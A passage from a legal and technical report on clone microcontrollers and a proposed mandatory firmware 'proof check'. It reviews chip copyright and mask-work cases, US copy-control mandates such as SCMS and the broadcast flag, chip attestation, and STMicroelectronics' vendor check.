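The Japanese company NEC began selling its versions in 1981, before it had a copyright licence, and Ingram found them to be bit-for-bit copies. Intel sued in 1982, according to Babbage's *Intel vs NEC* (2023) in the history newsletter The Chip Letter. NEC said it had thought Intel was happy for it to be a second source. NEC settled in February 1983 and agreed to pay Intel a royalty on each processor.

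That dispute and the later one were about microcode, a program built into the processor. A single instruction in a customer's software, such as "move this number from one register to another", requires several smaller steps inside the chip. Microcode controls the circuits that carry out these steps. The 8086's microcode had 512 lines of 21 bits each.

In March 1984 NEC launched two processors, the V20 and V30. The V20 fitted the socket of Intel's 8088 and ran the same programs, so the owner of an IBM PC could swap one chip for the other. At the same clock speed, the V20 was 5% to 30% faster. NEC had written new microcode, with 29-bit lines, for a different internal design, and believed it owed no royalties on these chips.

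Intel warned NEC's potential customers that they might face lawsuits if they used the new chips. In December 1984 NEC asked a federal court in California to declare that it had not infringed, and Intel counterclaimed.

Intel and NEC agreed that NEC's processors, including the V20, used the 8086's instruction set and had similar hardware, and Intel did not claim that either fact violated its rights. The companies had also licensed each other's patents in 1976. Their dispute was therefore about copyright in the microcode.

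NEC argued that microcode was part of the machine and so could not be a computer program protected by copyright. If the court had agreed, NEC could have sold the chips under its patent licence (Los Angeles Times, 1988). But the second judge, William Gray, held in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1989) that microcode fits the definition of a program that Congress had added to the Copyright Act in 1980: a set of instructions that a computer uses to bring about a certain result.

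NEC's position on copying was weak. It admitted having had access to Intel's microcode, and Hiroaki Kaneko, the main author of the V20's microcode, had earlier extracted and studied Intel's. The two programs had similarities, including the way they worked around the same hardware fault.

NEC's American lawyers arranged for someone to write new microcode in case they lost. The work was done in a "clean room", a procedure that keeps the programmer away from the original code. An engineer who had studied Intel's chips wrote a specification of how the hardware worked, and a programmer who had never seen Intel's microcode wrote a new version from that specification.

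The programmer was Gary Davidian, who had written microcode for minicomputers at Data General. He started in August 1986 with specifications, a software emulator of the chip and a set of tests the code had to pass. He sent questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo. NEC had allowed six months and promised a bonus for each day saved. Davidian finished in 15 days, although the code later needed small adjustments because the emulator did not exactly match the real chip.

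Davidian's new microcode was meant to replace NEC's if the court ruled against NEC. It was more useful as evidence, because parts of it, like parts of NEC's, closely resembled Intel's. Davidian could not have copied those parts, so the hardware and the instruction set must have left a programmer few sensible ways to write them.

This mattered because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. When an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, protecting the expression would also give its owner control of the idea. Gray held that a shortage of alternatives did not deprive Intel of its copyright, but was relevant to whether NEC had infringed it. NEC had to show that such constraints existed, and Davidian's code helped it do so. Gray called the code "compelling evidence" and ruled in February 1989 that NEC had not infringed.

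Gary Davidian's clean-room code showed that similarities to Intel's code could arise without copying, but it could not reveal what Kaneko had done. The summary of the Computer History Museum's *Davidian, Gary oral history, part 1 of 2* (2019) therefore goes too far in describing the clean-room code as proof that NEC did not copy Intel's. Tech Monitor reported from the final hearings that NEC considered the clean-room code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

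Gray also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some of its licensees, including NEC, had sold chips without the copyright notice that US law then required. Ingram had excused the omission in 1986 but later withdrew from the case because he held $80 of Intel stock through an investment club. The finding of non-infringement did not depend on the forfeiture, so NEC would have won even if every chip had carried the notice.

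After the ruling, Tech Monitor advised that the maker of an equivalent processor would probably need to show that its engineers had no access to the original code. This was prudent, but NEC won even though Kaneko had seen Intel's microcode. A newsletter editor predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* that the ruling would make chips difficult to copy. The editor reasoned that one chip can hardly work like another without the same microcode, but the V20 was evidence against that.

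NEC won almost five years after it launched the chips. Babbage thinks the legal doubt had very likely kept PC makers from using them, and by then Intel had moved on to the 80386, which it refused to license to second sources. A lawful compatible chip can therefore lose much of its market before a court confirms that it is lawful.

### Microchip's failed claim over the PIC16C

Of the five cases, *Microchip v. Shanghai Haier* is the closest to this report's subject. Microchip Technology, an American company, makes PIC microcontrollers. It sued Shanghai Haier for 11.47 million yuan, a little under $2 million, alleging that the Chinese company had copied the microcode and manuals of Microchip's PIC16C chips. The claim failed because Microchip did not prove the copying. Reports of the final ruling appeared in 2013.

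The outcome is consistent with NEC's victory. A chip can respond to the same instructions as the original because its designers copied the code, or because they read the manual and wrote their own. A copyright owner has to prove copying, and the chip's behaviour alone does not prove it. Direct comparison of the code is much better evidence, and ST would have that evidence in a claim over the copied bootloaders in the APM32 and CKS32.

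### The copied memory cell in *Brooktree v. AMD*

Brooktree, a small Californian company, sold chips that produced the colours on computer displays. One of them replaced a set of 36 earlier chips. About 80% of its area was a memory array, which Brooktree's engineers had built by repeating a ten-transistor cell more than six thousand times.

In 1986, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) set out to make a product to compete with Brooktree's. William Plants, the engineer in charge of the memory cell, had one of Brooktree's chips opened and photographed, which the mask-work statute allows. In a report that June, he wrongly concluded that each cell had eight transistors, and he spent the next six months trying to design a working cell with eight.

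By January 1987, AMD's supervisors worried that the project had "gotten bogged down" and suggested another look at Brooktree's chip. Plants looked again and soon switched to ten transistors in Brooktree's arrangement, solving the problem in a week. At trial, Plants said the idea had come from a job candidate, who did not testify and who, according to another AMD witness, had died.

AMD had a substantial paper trail and pointed to two and a half years of work that cost more than $3 million. It argued that a pirate would have finished in months. Brooktree replied that the papers on the memory cell recorded only AMD's failures, and that once AMD understood the original cell, it produced a nearly identical one without further experiments.

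The jury also heard evidence about the layouts. Plants agreed that the same ten-transistor circuit could be laid out in an almost unlimited number of ways, but had never tried moving the transistors. Brooktree's designer had tried about six arrangements. Plants's early version even had the same 45-degree angles as Brooktree's cell, where they followed from Brooktree's own design rules. AMD's production engineers later asked for the angles to be removed because they did not suit AMD's manufacturing process.

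The jury found for Brooktree, and the appeal court upheld its verdict on the mask works in 1992. AMD argued that it had not copied the other 20% of the chip, but Newman held that copying an important part was enough. The jury could weigh the paper trail as evidence of independent work, but it did not prove originality by itself. The statute also did not excuse copying by a company that had first tried and failed to design its own chip. The jury's $26 million award to Brooktree covered its patents as well as its mask works.

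AMD would have been entitled to use its discovery that the cell had ten transistors, but it wrongly copied Brooktree's arrangement of them as well. Designers of compatible chips can therefore safely learn how a circuit works, but they need to draw their own version and keep records that show they did.

### Two small blocks and a floor plan

A Chinese court applied a similar rule to a much smaller share of a chip. In *HiTrend v. Renergy* (2014), the court affirmed that reverse engineering is lawful but ruled that Renergy could not use two small blocks copied from HiTrend's layout in its own product. Renergy had to pay RMB 3.2 million, or about half a million US dollars.

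*Altera v. Clear Logic* also extended protection, from the details of a chip's layout to the arrangement of its larger parts. Altera, an American company, made programmable logic chips, which customers configured for particular jobs with Altera's software. The software produced a bitstream, a file that described the configuration.

Clear Logic offered customers a cheaper way to produce the finished design in quantity. Customers sent it the bitstream, and it made a chip with that configuration permanently fixed. Such conversions normally took months and often failed at the first attempt. Clear Logic needed only a few weeks, and its chips almost always worked in place of Altera's.

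Altera sued Clear Logic over the layouts of three chip families. It argued mainly that Clear Logic had placed groups of transistors in the same positions and connected them in the same way. Clear Logic said that it had laid out the individual transistors differently, and that the arrangement of the groups was only an idea, which section 902(c) does not protect.

In *Altera Corporation v. Clear Logic, Inc* (2005), the appeal court sided with Altera. Procter Hug accepted that a designer's preliminary floor plan is an idea. But once the groups have fixed positions on the chip, they are part of the mask work and affect its speed and efficiency. It was for the jury to decide whether the similarities mattered more than the differences, and the jury had rejected Clear Logic's reverse-engineering defence for all three families.

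A competitor can thus redraw every transistor and still infringe if it keeps the larger blocks where they were. Another judge on the panel, Pamela Rymer, agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that the statute does not protect a chip's function. Her point is the more important one for compatible chips, because their purpose is to match the original's function.

Besides its layout claim, Altera won a claim based on its software licence, which allowed customers to use the program only to configure chips made by Altera. Customers breached the licence by sending bitstreams to Clear Logic, and the jury found that Clear Logic had induced them to do so. Clear Logic objected that Altera was using its copyright in software to control the market for chips. The court rejected this argument because copyright misuse is a defence only to a copyright claim, and Altera had not made one.

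The court awarded Altera $30.6 million in damages and $5.4 million in interest across all its claims, and issued an injunction barring Clear Logic from continuing. Contracts can therefore restrict compatible chips that copyright and mask-work law would allow. A company could have designed an original layout and still lost on the licence claim if its business depended on customers' use of Altera's software. ST's software licence contains a similar restriction.

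### Why owners often do not sue

These rulings give an incomplete picture of the market because many possible disputes never reach court. In the processor industry of the 1990s, each large company held so many patents that competitors could hardly avoid infringing some of them. Belgard and Gwennap (1997) wrote that the companies usually overlooked minor infringements because a lawsuit would invite an equally damaging countersuit. Their article covered an exception, Digital Equipment Corporation's suit against Intel.

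Mask-work suits are even rarer. *Brooktree* was the only published decision under the mask-work statute in its first eight years. Hsieh's *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law* (2018) found that nobody had litigated under the statute since *Altera*.

Kasch offers a technical explanation for the lack of lawsuits. In the 1970s a company could photograph a chip, reproduce the masks and get a working product. As manufacturing grew more complicated, a photographic copy no longer worked without extensive engineering, so a competitor might as well improve the design. The separate layouts of the STM32F103 replacements fit this explanation. But Kasch also expected better design software to make direct copying easier again, so the lack of lawsuits may partly reflect owners' doubts about an untested law.

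A right-holder may also prefer to be paid. Intel's first dispute with NEC ended with a royalty, and NEC kept selling the chips. A royalty is a sensible way to settle a dispute over copying, but it would not fix a chip that lacked a safety function.

### Why leaving out a proof check does not infringe

All the defendants in these cases were accused of taking something from the original. Altera also accused Clear Logic of leading customers to break a contract. A company that leaves out a proof check takes nothing from the original by doing so. Clear Logic's chips likewise lacked one of the original's main functions, because customers could reprogram Altera's chips but not Clear Logic's. Altera's claims concerned the layouts and the licence, and the missing function gave it no additional claim.

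With patents, an omission can even turn an infringing chip into a lawful one. Suppose that the maker of a popular microcontroller patents its proof check, and the broadest claim has four elements:

- a processor that runs stored firmware
- permanent memory that holds a public key
- a circuit that uses the key to check the firmware's signature
- a switch that keeps the motor outputs off until the check succeeds

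A rival infringes the patent and needs a licence if its chip has all four elements of the claim, but not if the chip omits two of them, the checking circuit and the switch. AMD made a similar argument against one of Brooktree's patents, saying that its chips always lacked one of the claimed elements. Brooktree's expert testified that every element was present, and the jury found infringement. An expert would have no basis for such testimony about a chip with no proof check.

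Copyright also gives rival chipmakers a reason to leave the check out. If the check is in the chip's permanent start-up code, a rival that copies that code risks a lawsuit, and omitting the check leaves less code to copy. The makers of the APM32 and CKS32 would be the most likely to carry a check over from the original, and also the most likely to face a copyright claim for it.

A rival that wants to include the check can use NEC's clean-room method. One team would describe the signature format and the registers that the firmware uses, and a programmer who had never seen the original code would write a new check from that description. If parts of the new code resembled the original because the format left no alternative, the ruling in NEC's favour would help the rival defend them. But the method cannot reproduce a secret key, so it would not be enough where another device requires attestation.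 It also would not protect the rival from a patent claim, because independent invention is no defence to infringement.

Private rights could help enforce a proof check. A company that owned patents on another essential part of a microcontroller could license them only to makers that include the check, and it could write the same condition into its software licence. A maker that advertised a check its chip did not have could also face a claim for false advertising.

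Licence conditions and false-advertising claims are weak substitutes for a mandate. Licence conditions work only against rivals that need the licensed invention or software, and the owner decides whether to impose them. An owner wanting to protect its sales could refuse licences to everyone, including rivals with a good check. Altera's licence excluded all other makers' chips, whatever their quality. A maker would avoid a false-advertising claim if it truthfully described its chip as having no proof check.

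The people a proof check is meant to protect also have no part in these disputes. Only the owner of a mask work, or a company with an exclusive licence to all the rights in it, can sue for its infringement. A worker standing next to an unchecked robot arm has no claim under that statute, and neither does a safety regulator. The danger from the arm also outlasts the rights, which expire after ten years for a mask work and generally twenty years from filing for a patent.

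Preventing makers from omitting the check therefore requires a mandate that a public authority can enforce whether or not anyone copied anything. Such a law would also have to deal with patents on the check. If one company held a patent on the only practical way to comply, its competitors would need its permission to make lawful chips. The legislature would need to require licences on reasonable terms or set a standard that makers could meet in more than one way.

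## Copy-control circuits that US law required in recorders and receivers

US authorities have three times required copy controls in every consumer device of a certain kind, regardless of manufacturer. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered digital music recorders. Section 1201(k) of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, covered analogue video recorders. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, issued the "broadcast flag" rule for digital television receivers, but a court struck it down before manufacturers had to comply.

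These rules protected copyright owners' income rather than safety. They are still useful precedents for a proof-check mandate because they banned honestly labelled products for lacking a function that many buyers would rather not have. The ban applied whether or not the maker had copied a competitor's design.

### Marks that stop second-generation copies

Analogue cassettes lose quality with each generation of copying, but digital copies stay nearly perfect. The Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) limits repeated digital copying with marks sent alongside the music. The signal from a commercial disc indicates that the music is under copyright and that the disc is an original. A recorder with SCMS can copy the disc any number of times, but it marks each result as a copy, and SCMS recorders will not copy a recording with that mark.

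Section 1002 of the copyright statute, reproduced in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use's *Chapter 10. Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, bans anyone from importing, manufacturing or distributing a digital audio recording device unless it has SCMS, a system with "the same functional characteristics", or another system that the Secretary of Commerce has certified. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* still contained this ban in September 2025.

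The Act protects lawful competitors by allowing functionally equivalent systems. A company can design its own circuit, and its recorder complies if it exchanges accurate marks with SCMS devices. Competitors would not have this option under attestation that accepts only the original maker's keys. But SCMS marks use no secret key, so they are also easy to forge, and the Act relies on a legal ban on false marks.

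Section 1002 separately bans products and services whose main purpose or effect is to bypass the system. A proof-check mandate would need both a ban on chips that lack the check and a ban on bypassing it. A ban on bypassing alone would miss a chip with no check, because that chip bypasses nothing. It would, however, cover a chip that always returns "pass", which might satisfy a carelessly worded requirement to include a check.

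Importers, manufacturers and distributors are all liable. The Act defines manufacturing as producing or assembling a product in the United States, so a foreign factory that sells only abroad is not a manufacturer, but a company that imports its recorders is liable. The Act covers only devices of a type that people commonly buy for their own use, so a bare chip sold to factories would probably fall outside it, and the duty would rest on the companies that import, make or distribute the finished recorder.

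Copyright owners can recover up to $2,500 per device, and a court can order a violator's stock modified or destroyed. A seller who had no reason to know of the violation can still owe $250 or more in total. Anyone else injured by a violation can sue for actual losses. A similar clause in a proof-check mandate would let a worker hurt by an unchecked robot arm sue, which mask-work law does not allow.

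A maker can document compliance, but the Act does not require proof before sale. The Secretary of Commerce must provide a procedure for verifying, at an interested party's request, that an alternative system works like SCMS. Before a new device goes on sale, its maker and a copyright owner can agree to binding arbitration on whether section 1002 covers it. The Librarian of Congress reviews the arbitrators' decision and publishes it. This would be a useful model for a chipmaker unsure whether its product needs a proof check if neither party could refuse to take part.

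### The music player outside the definition

The ban extends only as far as three definitions, each of which depends on the next:

- A *digital audio recording device* is a consumer device that can make digital audio copied recordings for private use, and whose digital recording function is designed or marketed primarily for that purpose.
- A *digital audio copied recording* is a digital reproduction of a digital musical recording, whether the device makes it directly from that recording or indirectly from a transmission.
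- A *digital musical recording* is a physical object that holds only sounds and material incidental to them.

In the late 1990s Diamond Multimedia sold the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music, which owners loaded as MP3 files from a personal computer. The Rio had no SCMS, so the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the large record companies, sued to stop its manufacture and sale. The RIAA also demanded the royalty that the Act imposes on recorders, which is 2% of the price, normally between $1 and $8 per device.

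The RIAA lost *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999). Judge O'Scannlain first considered the computer hard drive from which the Rio made its copies. Although a hard drive is a physical object, it is not a digital musical recording because it holds programs and databases as well as sounds. The Act also expressly excludes objects that contain computer programs. The Rio therefore did not copy directly from a digital musical recording.

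The Rio could still have been a recording device if it copied from a transmission, such as a radio broadcast. But it could receive music only through a cable from a computer, and the cable did not carry a transmission in that sense. RIAA replied that someone could record a broadcast, put it on a computer and then load it onto the Rio, which would be copying "indirectly" from a transmission.

O'Scannlain read the word differently. On his reading, the Act covers a device that records a song from the radio, because the device copies the underlying disc indirectly, through the broadcast. RIAA's reading made little sense, because the Act would then have covered second-hand recordings of broadcasts but not recordings made straight from the radio. The Rio could not record a transmission itself, so it was not a digital audio recording device and did not need SCMS.

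The trial judge had also refused to halt sales, but had warned that exempting hard drives would gut the Act, because any maker could escape it by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true and replied that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". Computers are outside the Act because their main purpose is to run programs and store data, not to copy music, so a computer could do the same job as a regulated recorder without any copy control.

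SCMS would have had no effect in the Rio anyway. MP3 files generally carried no copyright marks, and the technical standard required recorders to accept unmarked music and label the copy as an original. The Act does not require anyone to mark music. As O'Scannlain noted, the Rio could not pass its files on to another device, so it allowed less copying without SCMS than SCMS permits. A proof check would instead have to refuse any program that lacks a proof, because a chip that accepted such programs could contain a working check and still run everything.

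### The named signal in section 1201(k)

Film companies protected video cassettes from copying with a technology from Macrovision, which added pulses to parts of the signal that a television does not display. The pulses misled the automatic gain control, a circuit in video recorders that adjusts the recording level to the strength of the incoming signal. The copy came out dim or unstable, while the original played normally.

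This protection worked only if the recorder's gain control reacted to the pulses. An engineer could design a different circuit that didn't react to them, and the recorder would then record a clean picture without including any part meant to defeat the protection. The maker of such a recorder was in much the same position as a company whose compatible chip leaves out a proof check.

Starting 18 months after the law's enactment, section 1201(k) banned making, importing or selling new consumer VHS recorders that did not respond to the gain-control technology, and it imposed similar duties for other analogue formats. Anyone in the supply chain could be liable, because a breach counts as a breach of section 1201(b), the U.S. Code's ban on trafficking in products that defeat copyright protection. Congress also barred film companies from using the technology to stop people from recording ordinary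 free broadcasts.

Professional recorders and lawfully made second-hand ones were exempt. The section applies only to machines that record on magnetic tape in analogue form, so it does not cover digital recorders, including computers and hard-disk recorders that could save the same film. Naming the technology made the duty precise but tied it to formats that buyers were about to abandon.

The section created no certificate or public register, but compliance was easy to test because many households owned a protected cassette and could try to copy it. A robot arm would be harder to test this way, since few owners would have an unsigned program to try on it.

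Section 1201(c)(3) sets the opposite rule for other products. *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (FCC, 2003) quotes its text, under which nothing in section 1201 requires a maker to design a product, or select its parts, to respond to "any particular technological measure". The maker loses this protection if the product is itself a circumvention device. A company can therefore build an ordinary product that section 1201(k) does not cover from parts that do not recognise a protection signal.

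Omitting a copy-control response is lawful under the general rule, but Congress made it unlawful for analogue video recorders by naming the device and the required response. A proof-check mandate would have to be just as explicit.

### Receivers that had to obey the broadcast flag

US television stations broadcast digital programmes without encryption, so any suitable receiver can produce a high-quality copy that can be shared online. The broadcast flag is a short code in the signal that marks a programme as not for indiscriminate redistribution, without changing the programme. A receiver that does not respond to the flag works normally, so the scheme depended on building that response into every new receiver.

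The FCC considered encrypting the broadcasts instead. A receiver without the right technology would have shown nothing, just as a robot arm that requires attestation will not move with an unapproved chip. The FCC accepted that encryption is generally more secure but rejected it, mainly because it would have taken longer and made existing receivers obsolete. With the flag, old receivers would keep working, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC adopts digital broadcast flag* (2003), recordings made on new compliant products would not play on old equipment.

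The rule applied to products containing a demodulator, the component that turns a received signal into a stream of data. The FCC defined a demodulator as a component, or set of components, designed to perform any of four named kinds of demodulation for digital television reception. Because the definition depended on function, the rule covered computers with television tuners as fully as televisions. The FCC said that exempting computers would create arbitrary distinctions and defeat the rule.

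The rule did not cover products without a tuner. TV Technology's *FCC Adopts Anti-Piracy Protection For DTV* (2003) listed digital video recorders, DVD players and computers among them. The rule's definition was also unintentionally broad. TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* noted that the definition had no specific exemption for professional demodulators or test equipment.

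A compliant product could send a flagged programme to an analogue output, to a digital output with approved protection, or by a few other permitted routes. Nearly the same limits applied to programmes that the product had not checked for the flag. A maker therefore gained little by leaving out the flag detector, because its product would have had to treat every programme as flagged. A proof-check mandate could adopt this default by requiring a controller to treat an unchecked program as one that had failed the check.

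Software was harder to classify. General-purpose radio hardware can pass a raw signal to a computer, where a program such as the open-source GNU Radio demodulates it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had asked the FCC to exclude software demodulators. The FCC postponed the question and invited more comments, and EFF's *FNPRM Comments* (2004) addressed it again. A proof-check mandate could face the same difficulty if a designer moved motor control from a regulated microcontroller to software on an ordinary computer.

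### Demodulators sold as separate parts

No one can show that a bare demodulator chip complies, because the outputs that the rule restricts are elsewhere in the finished product. A manufacturer or importer could sell one only inside a compliant product or to a buyer who had promised in writing to follow the same rule. The same limits would apply if that buyer resold the chip. The FCC would keep the promises on file for public inspection, and breaking one would violate FCC rules.

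The ban on selling non-compliant finished products applied to everyone, so a shop could be liable as well as a manufacturer. Reselling a product was exempt from the ban if the product was made before the rule or first sold in compliance with it.

Similar promises could help control compatible microcontrollers. A chipmaker could sell an unchecked microcontroller to a washing-machine factory that had promised not to put it in a robot arm. If one turned up in a robot arm, investigators could trace the promises back to the company that broke its promise. A factory outside the country's jurisdiction could ignore the system, but the importer of its robot arms would still be liable for selling them.

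Only resellers, manufacturers, broadcasters and companies that retransmit programmes, such as cable operators, could have filed the promise for a bare demodulator, so the rules apparently left no way for a hobbyist to buy one from its maker for an experiment. The same restriction would be much more disruptive for microcontrollers, because hobbyists and students buy them in large numbers.

The FCC required only that the control withstand an "ordinary user" with widely available tools, such as screwdrivers, soldering irons and debuggers. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which represents the film studios, had wanted protection that would withstand experts. The FCC regarded the flag as a "speed bump" that would be worthwhile even if some people got past it.

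That standard would be too low for the proof check that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Even the flawed readout protection in the STM32F103 and its replacements might have met it, because attacking it required expert knowledge.

The FCC planned to handle suspected failures in receivers through complaints rather than require makers to have each receiver certified, but it did have to approve the technologies that protected digital outputs. The MPAA had proposed that approval by three major studios or broadcasting groups should suffice, but the FCC was wary of giving one industry so much control. Under the FCC's interim procedure, a technology's developer would submit a security analysis and evidence of reasonable, non-discriminatory licence terms, and others would have 20 days to object. A similar public process could determine which chipmakers' keys a robot's safety module accepts, so that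 the original maker could not exclude its competitors.

### Why the court struck down the flag

Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the rule. In one affidavit, a librarian at North Carolina State University described helping a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language television programme online for distance-learning students. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it. A proof check could similarly block a safe program whose author could not produce a proof.

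In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, published by FindLaw, Judge Harry Edwards decided the narrower question of whether Congress had given the FCC the power to make the rule. He explained that an agency has only the powers Congress delegates to it. The FCC had cited no statute that specifically let it regulate what receivers do with a programme. It relied instead on its "ancillary" power to make rules that support its other duties, but it can use that power only on subjects within its general authority over communication by wire and radio.

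The statute defines communication to include "apparatus" incidental to a transmission, and the FCC argued that this covered television receivers at all times. Edwards held that it covered them only while they were receiving. The flag had no effect until the broadcast was complete, so the FCC had no authority to impose the rule, which regulated receivers after reception had ended.

Earlier legislation supported this reading. Congress passed a law in 1962 to let the FCC require televisions to receive all channels, and another in 1982 to let it require home electronics to withstand radio interference. Neither law would have been necessary if the FCC already had general control over receiver design. The FCC also admitted that it had never before used its ancillary power over equipment makers in this way.

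The court struck down the rule on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the compliance date. It did not consider whether the flag was a good idea or conflicted with copyright law, so the ruling is not an argument against a similar requirement from Congress. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sale or distribution of demodulators, covered demodulator products, and peripheral TSP products* (2010) still contained the ban, which no longer had any force.

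An agency with power over drones or factory machinery could face a similar challenge if it tried to regulate the chips inside them without clear permission. An agency that must approve a product before sale is in a stronger position. In 2026, for example, the FCC barred approval of devices containing logic-bearing components from certain makers, but that rule depends on who made the component and does not require it to have any particular function.

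### Analysis: which controllers would need a proof check

A sales ban can stop an equivalent product that copies nothing, which patent, copyright and mask-work law cannot do. But it stops only products that fit its definition, and the three copy-control rules defined the banned products differently.

| Basis of the definition | Device covered | Equivalent outside it | Likely gap in a proof-check mandate |
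|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Digital audio recorder | Personal computer | General-purpose microcontroller |
| Named format | Analogue video recorder | Digital video recorder | New type of chip or machine |
| Function | Television demodulator | Possibly, software on general-purpose hardware | Control software on another processor |

A mandate covering "microcontrollers designed or marketed primarily for controlling robots" would probably not cover the STM32F103 and GD32F103, since manufacturers also put them in printers, scooters and USB security keys. A company could then legally build a robot arm around an unchecked GD32. The trial judge saw the same gap in the Audio Home Recording Act, though there it involved a computer rather than a microcontroller.

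A definition based on function would cover more. A mandate could apply to "any component, or set of components, that controls a motor by running stored instructions". That would include the GD32 in a robot arm, but also in a washing machine or a toy, and perhaps an engineer's test equipment. Almost every microcontroller maker would then have to include a proof check or show that its customers did not need one.

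The exemption for computers in the 1992 Act was probably deliberate. Diamond told the court that the exemption was part of a negotiated compromise, without which the computer industry would have vigorously opposed the Act, and supplied an affidavit from someone who took part in the talks. Diamond had an obvious interest in this account, but a 1992 Senate report also stated that a typical personal computer would not be a digital audio recording device. Six years later, Section 1201(c)(3) gave designers of general-purpose products similar protection.

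Such an exemption makes sense because a general-purpose device has many uses its maker cannot foresee, and a control designed for one use burdens all the others. A proof check in every microcontroller would raise the cost of many products that could not seriously hurt anyone, and it would obstruct people who write their own firmware.

The exemption is harder to defend when the omitted function protects people from injury. Record companies lost some control over copying when music moved to computers, but a similar gap in a robot-safety law could leave workers beside unchecked machines. A legislature could reduce the conflict by regulating finished machines according to what they can do, and regulating a chip only once someone installs it in such a machine. General-purpose microcontrollers would remain lawful without a check, and the manufacturer, importer and seller of a robot arm would be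 liable if its controller lacked one.

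## Printers and programming tools that refuse an unrecognised chip

A law that holds the seller of a robot arm liable for an unchecked controller helps only if someone finds out which chip is inside. Manufacturers can also design the rest of the product, or a service it depends on, to stop working with a chip it does not recognise. ST has built such a check into the software for programming its microcontrollers, and printer companies use one to reject other companies' cartridges.

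### Identification numbers and secret keys

The simplest way to recognise a chip is to read an identification number that its maker stored in it. The number never changes and anyone with an original chip can read it, so a rival can reproduce it, just as it reproduces the registers described in the manual.

Attestation relies on a secret instead. It uses a pair of keys: a private key that produces digital signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing. In a robot arm, the process could run as follows:

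1. During manufacture, the chipmaker sets a different private key in each chip, in memory that outsiders cannot read.
2. An authority confirms that the chip is an approved type and signs a certificate, a short file that contains the chip's public key.
3. When the arm starts, a separate safety module sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
4. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature and the certificate.
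5. The module checks the certificate with the authority's public key, then checks the signature with the chip's public key. If both are valid, it switches on the motors.

A rival cannot reuse a recorded reply, because the random number changes with each challenge. The module holds only public keys, so taking it apart reveals nothing that would help someone forge a reply.

A competitor can copy a chip's pins and registers from documents, but can't copy a well-protected private key. The readout protection in the STM32F103 and its five replacements was not good enough to keep a key secret.

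A correct reply shows only that a chip with an approved key took part. Whether that chip's proof check works depends on how well the authority tested the design. The chip that replies may not be the one driving the motors, since a factory could fit an approved chip just to answer challenges. Engineers can make this harder by routing the motor signals through the chip that replies.

### "Could not verify ST device"

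STM32CubeIDE is STMicroelectronics' program for writing, loading and debugging firmware. When an engineer connects a board, the program checks who made the microcontroller. If the check fails, it displays "Could not verify ST device" and disconnects. ST's manual for the part of the program that makes the connection, *STM32CubeIDE ST-LINK GDB server* (2026), lists this as error 18 and explains only that "the vendor information cannot be verified".

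In a log that PZwar (2019) posted on ST's forum in *How to deal wirh : Could not verify ST device! ?*, ST's software printed a vendor number just before it refused the chip. Arm's Keil development tool has a similar check for ST chips. Ukazu (2024), in *Not a genuine ST Device!*, found that this check reads a fixed number identifying the chip's maker and compares it with ST's. ST's own check therefore probably relies on a fixed number too, at least for older chips, although ST may have added other tests.

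Even a simple check catches many substitutes. In *Error in initializing ST-LINK device*, Fixer (2019) reported this error on hobby boards from several vendors. The error disappeared after Fixer replaced the microcontrollers with new ones from the distributor DigiKey. Another user in the thread had a board with a CKS32F103. When Peter Bensch closed the discussion for ST in April 2025, he wrote that the company supports only genuine products and has no commitment to make clones or fakes work with its firmware.

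The check also seems to reject some genuine chips. Ukazu's chip failed Keil's version of the check, and a forum regular guessed that it was counterfeit. ST then traced the chip, confirmed shipping it to DigiKey, and suggested a fault in the power supply or connection.

Other reports are less conclusive. Javier1 (2025), in *remote OpenOCD debugging, Could not verify ST device!*, reported that STM32CubeIDE had refused an authentic ST development board connected through a Raspberry Pi. In the log, the program on the Raspberry Pi rejects a command from ST's software shortly before the connection closes. The check may therefore have failed because it received no identification rather than the wrong one. In *STM32F407ZET6 Could not verify ST Device* (2023), a user with a similar setup got the error after updating the software, on a board that had worked for almost six years. The board came from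 AliExpress, an online marketplace, so its chip may not have been genuine.

untitled__666 (2025), in *Could not verify ST device on STM32F407VGT6*, had two boards of the same design and used the same programming probe on both. The software accepted one and refused the other, and the only visible difference was a small mark on the chips. Other users suspected a fake chip, a defective or write-protected one, or a fake probe, but nobody established the cause. An error message that covers all these possibilities is poor evidence that a chip is a substitute.

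Engineers can also use software that does not run the check. Several people in Fixer's thread found that two other ST programs loaded firmware into the chips that STM32CubeIDE had refused. *STM32F103T8U6 not recognized by cubeIDE as genuine* (anda3243, 2022) describes prototype boards with chips that were sold as genuine ST parts but that the engineer thought were 80% likely to be fake. After STM32CubeIDE refused them, the engineer switched to Rowley's CrossStudio, and a simple test program ran. The engineer still generated code with another ST program. The final product was to use a replacement chip sold under its own maker's name, which was cheaper and easier to buy in China, and the check did not change that plan.

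The check doesn't affect finished products, which start without connecting to STM32CubeIDE. A factory can develop firmware on ST's chip and load the same file into a GD32, as apparently happened with the Creality printers.

ST's licence is broader, at least as written. STMicroelectronics' *Software Package License Agreement*, revised in February 2026, covers ready-made code that engineers build into their firmware. Clause 4 requires them to use this code, including any modified version, "solely and exclusively" with processors made by or for ST. Any other use automatically ends the user's rights. The licence exempts open-source components, which keep their own terms.

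A company that puts firmware containing ST's restricted code on a GD32 therefore breaks the licence, much as Altera's customers broke theirs. GigaDevice can design and sell the chip without accepting the licence, and a product maker can avoid the restriction by using open-source code or writing its own.

### Lexmark's cartridge chip

Printers check the cartridge each time they start, so the owner cannot avoid the check by choosing different programming software. One such check led to the main American ruling on whether a competitor may build a chip that passes it.

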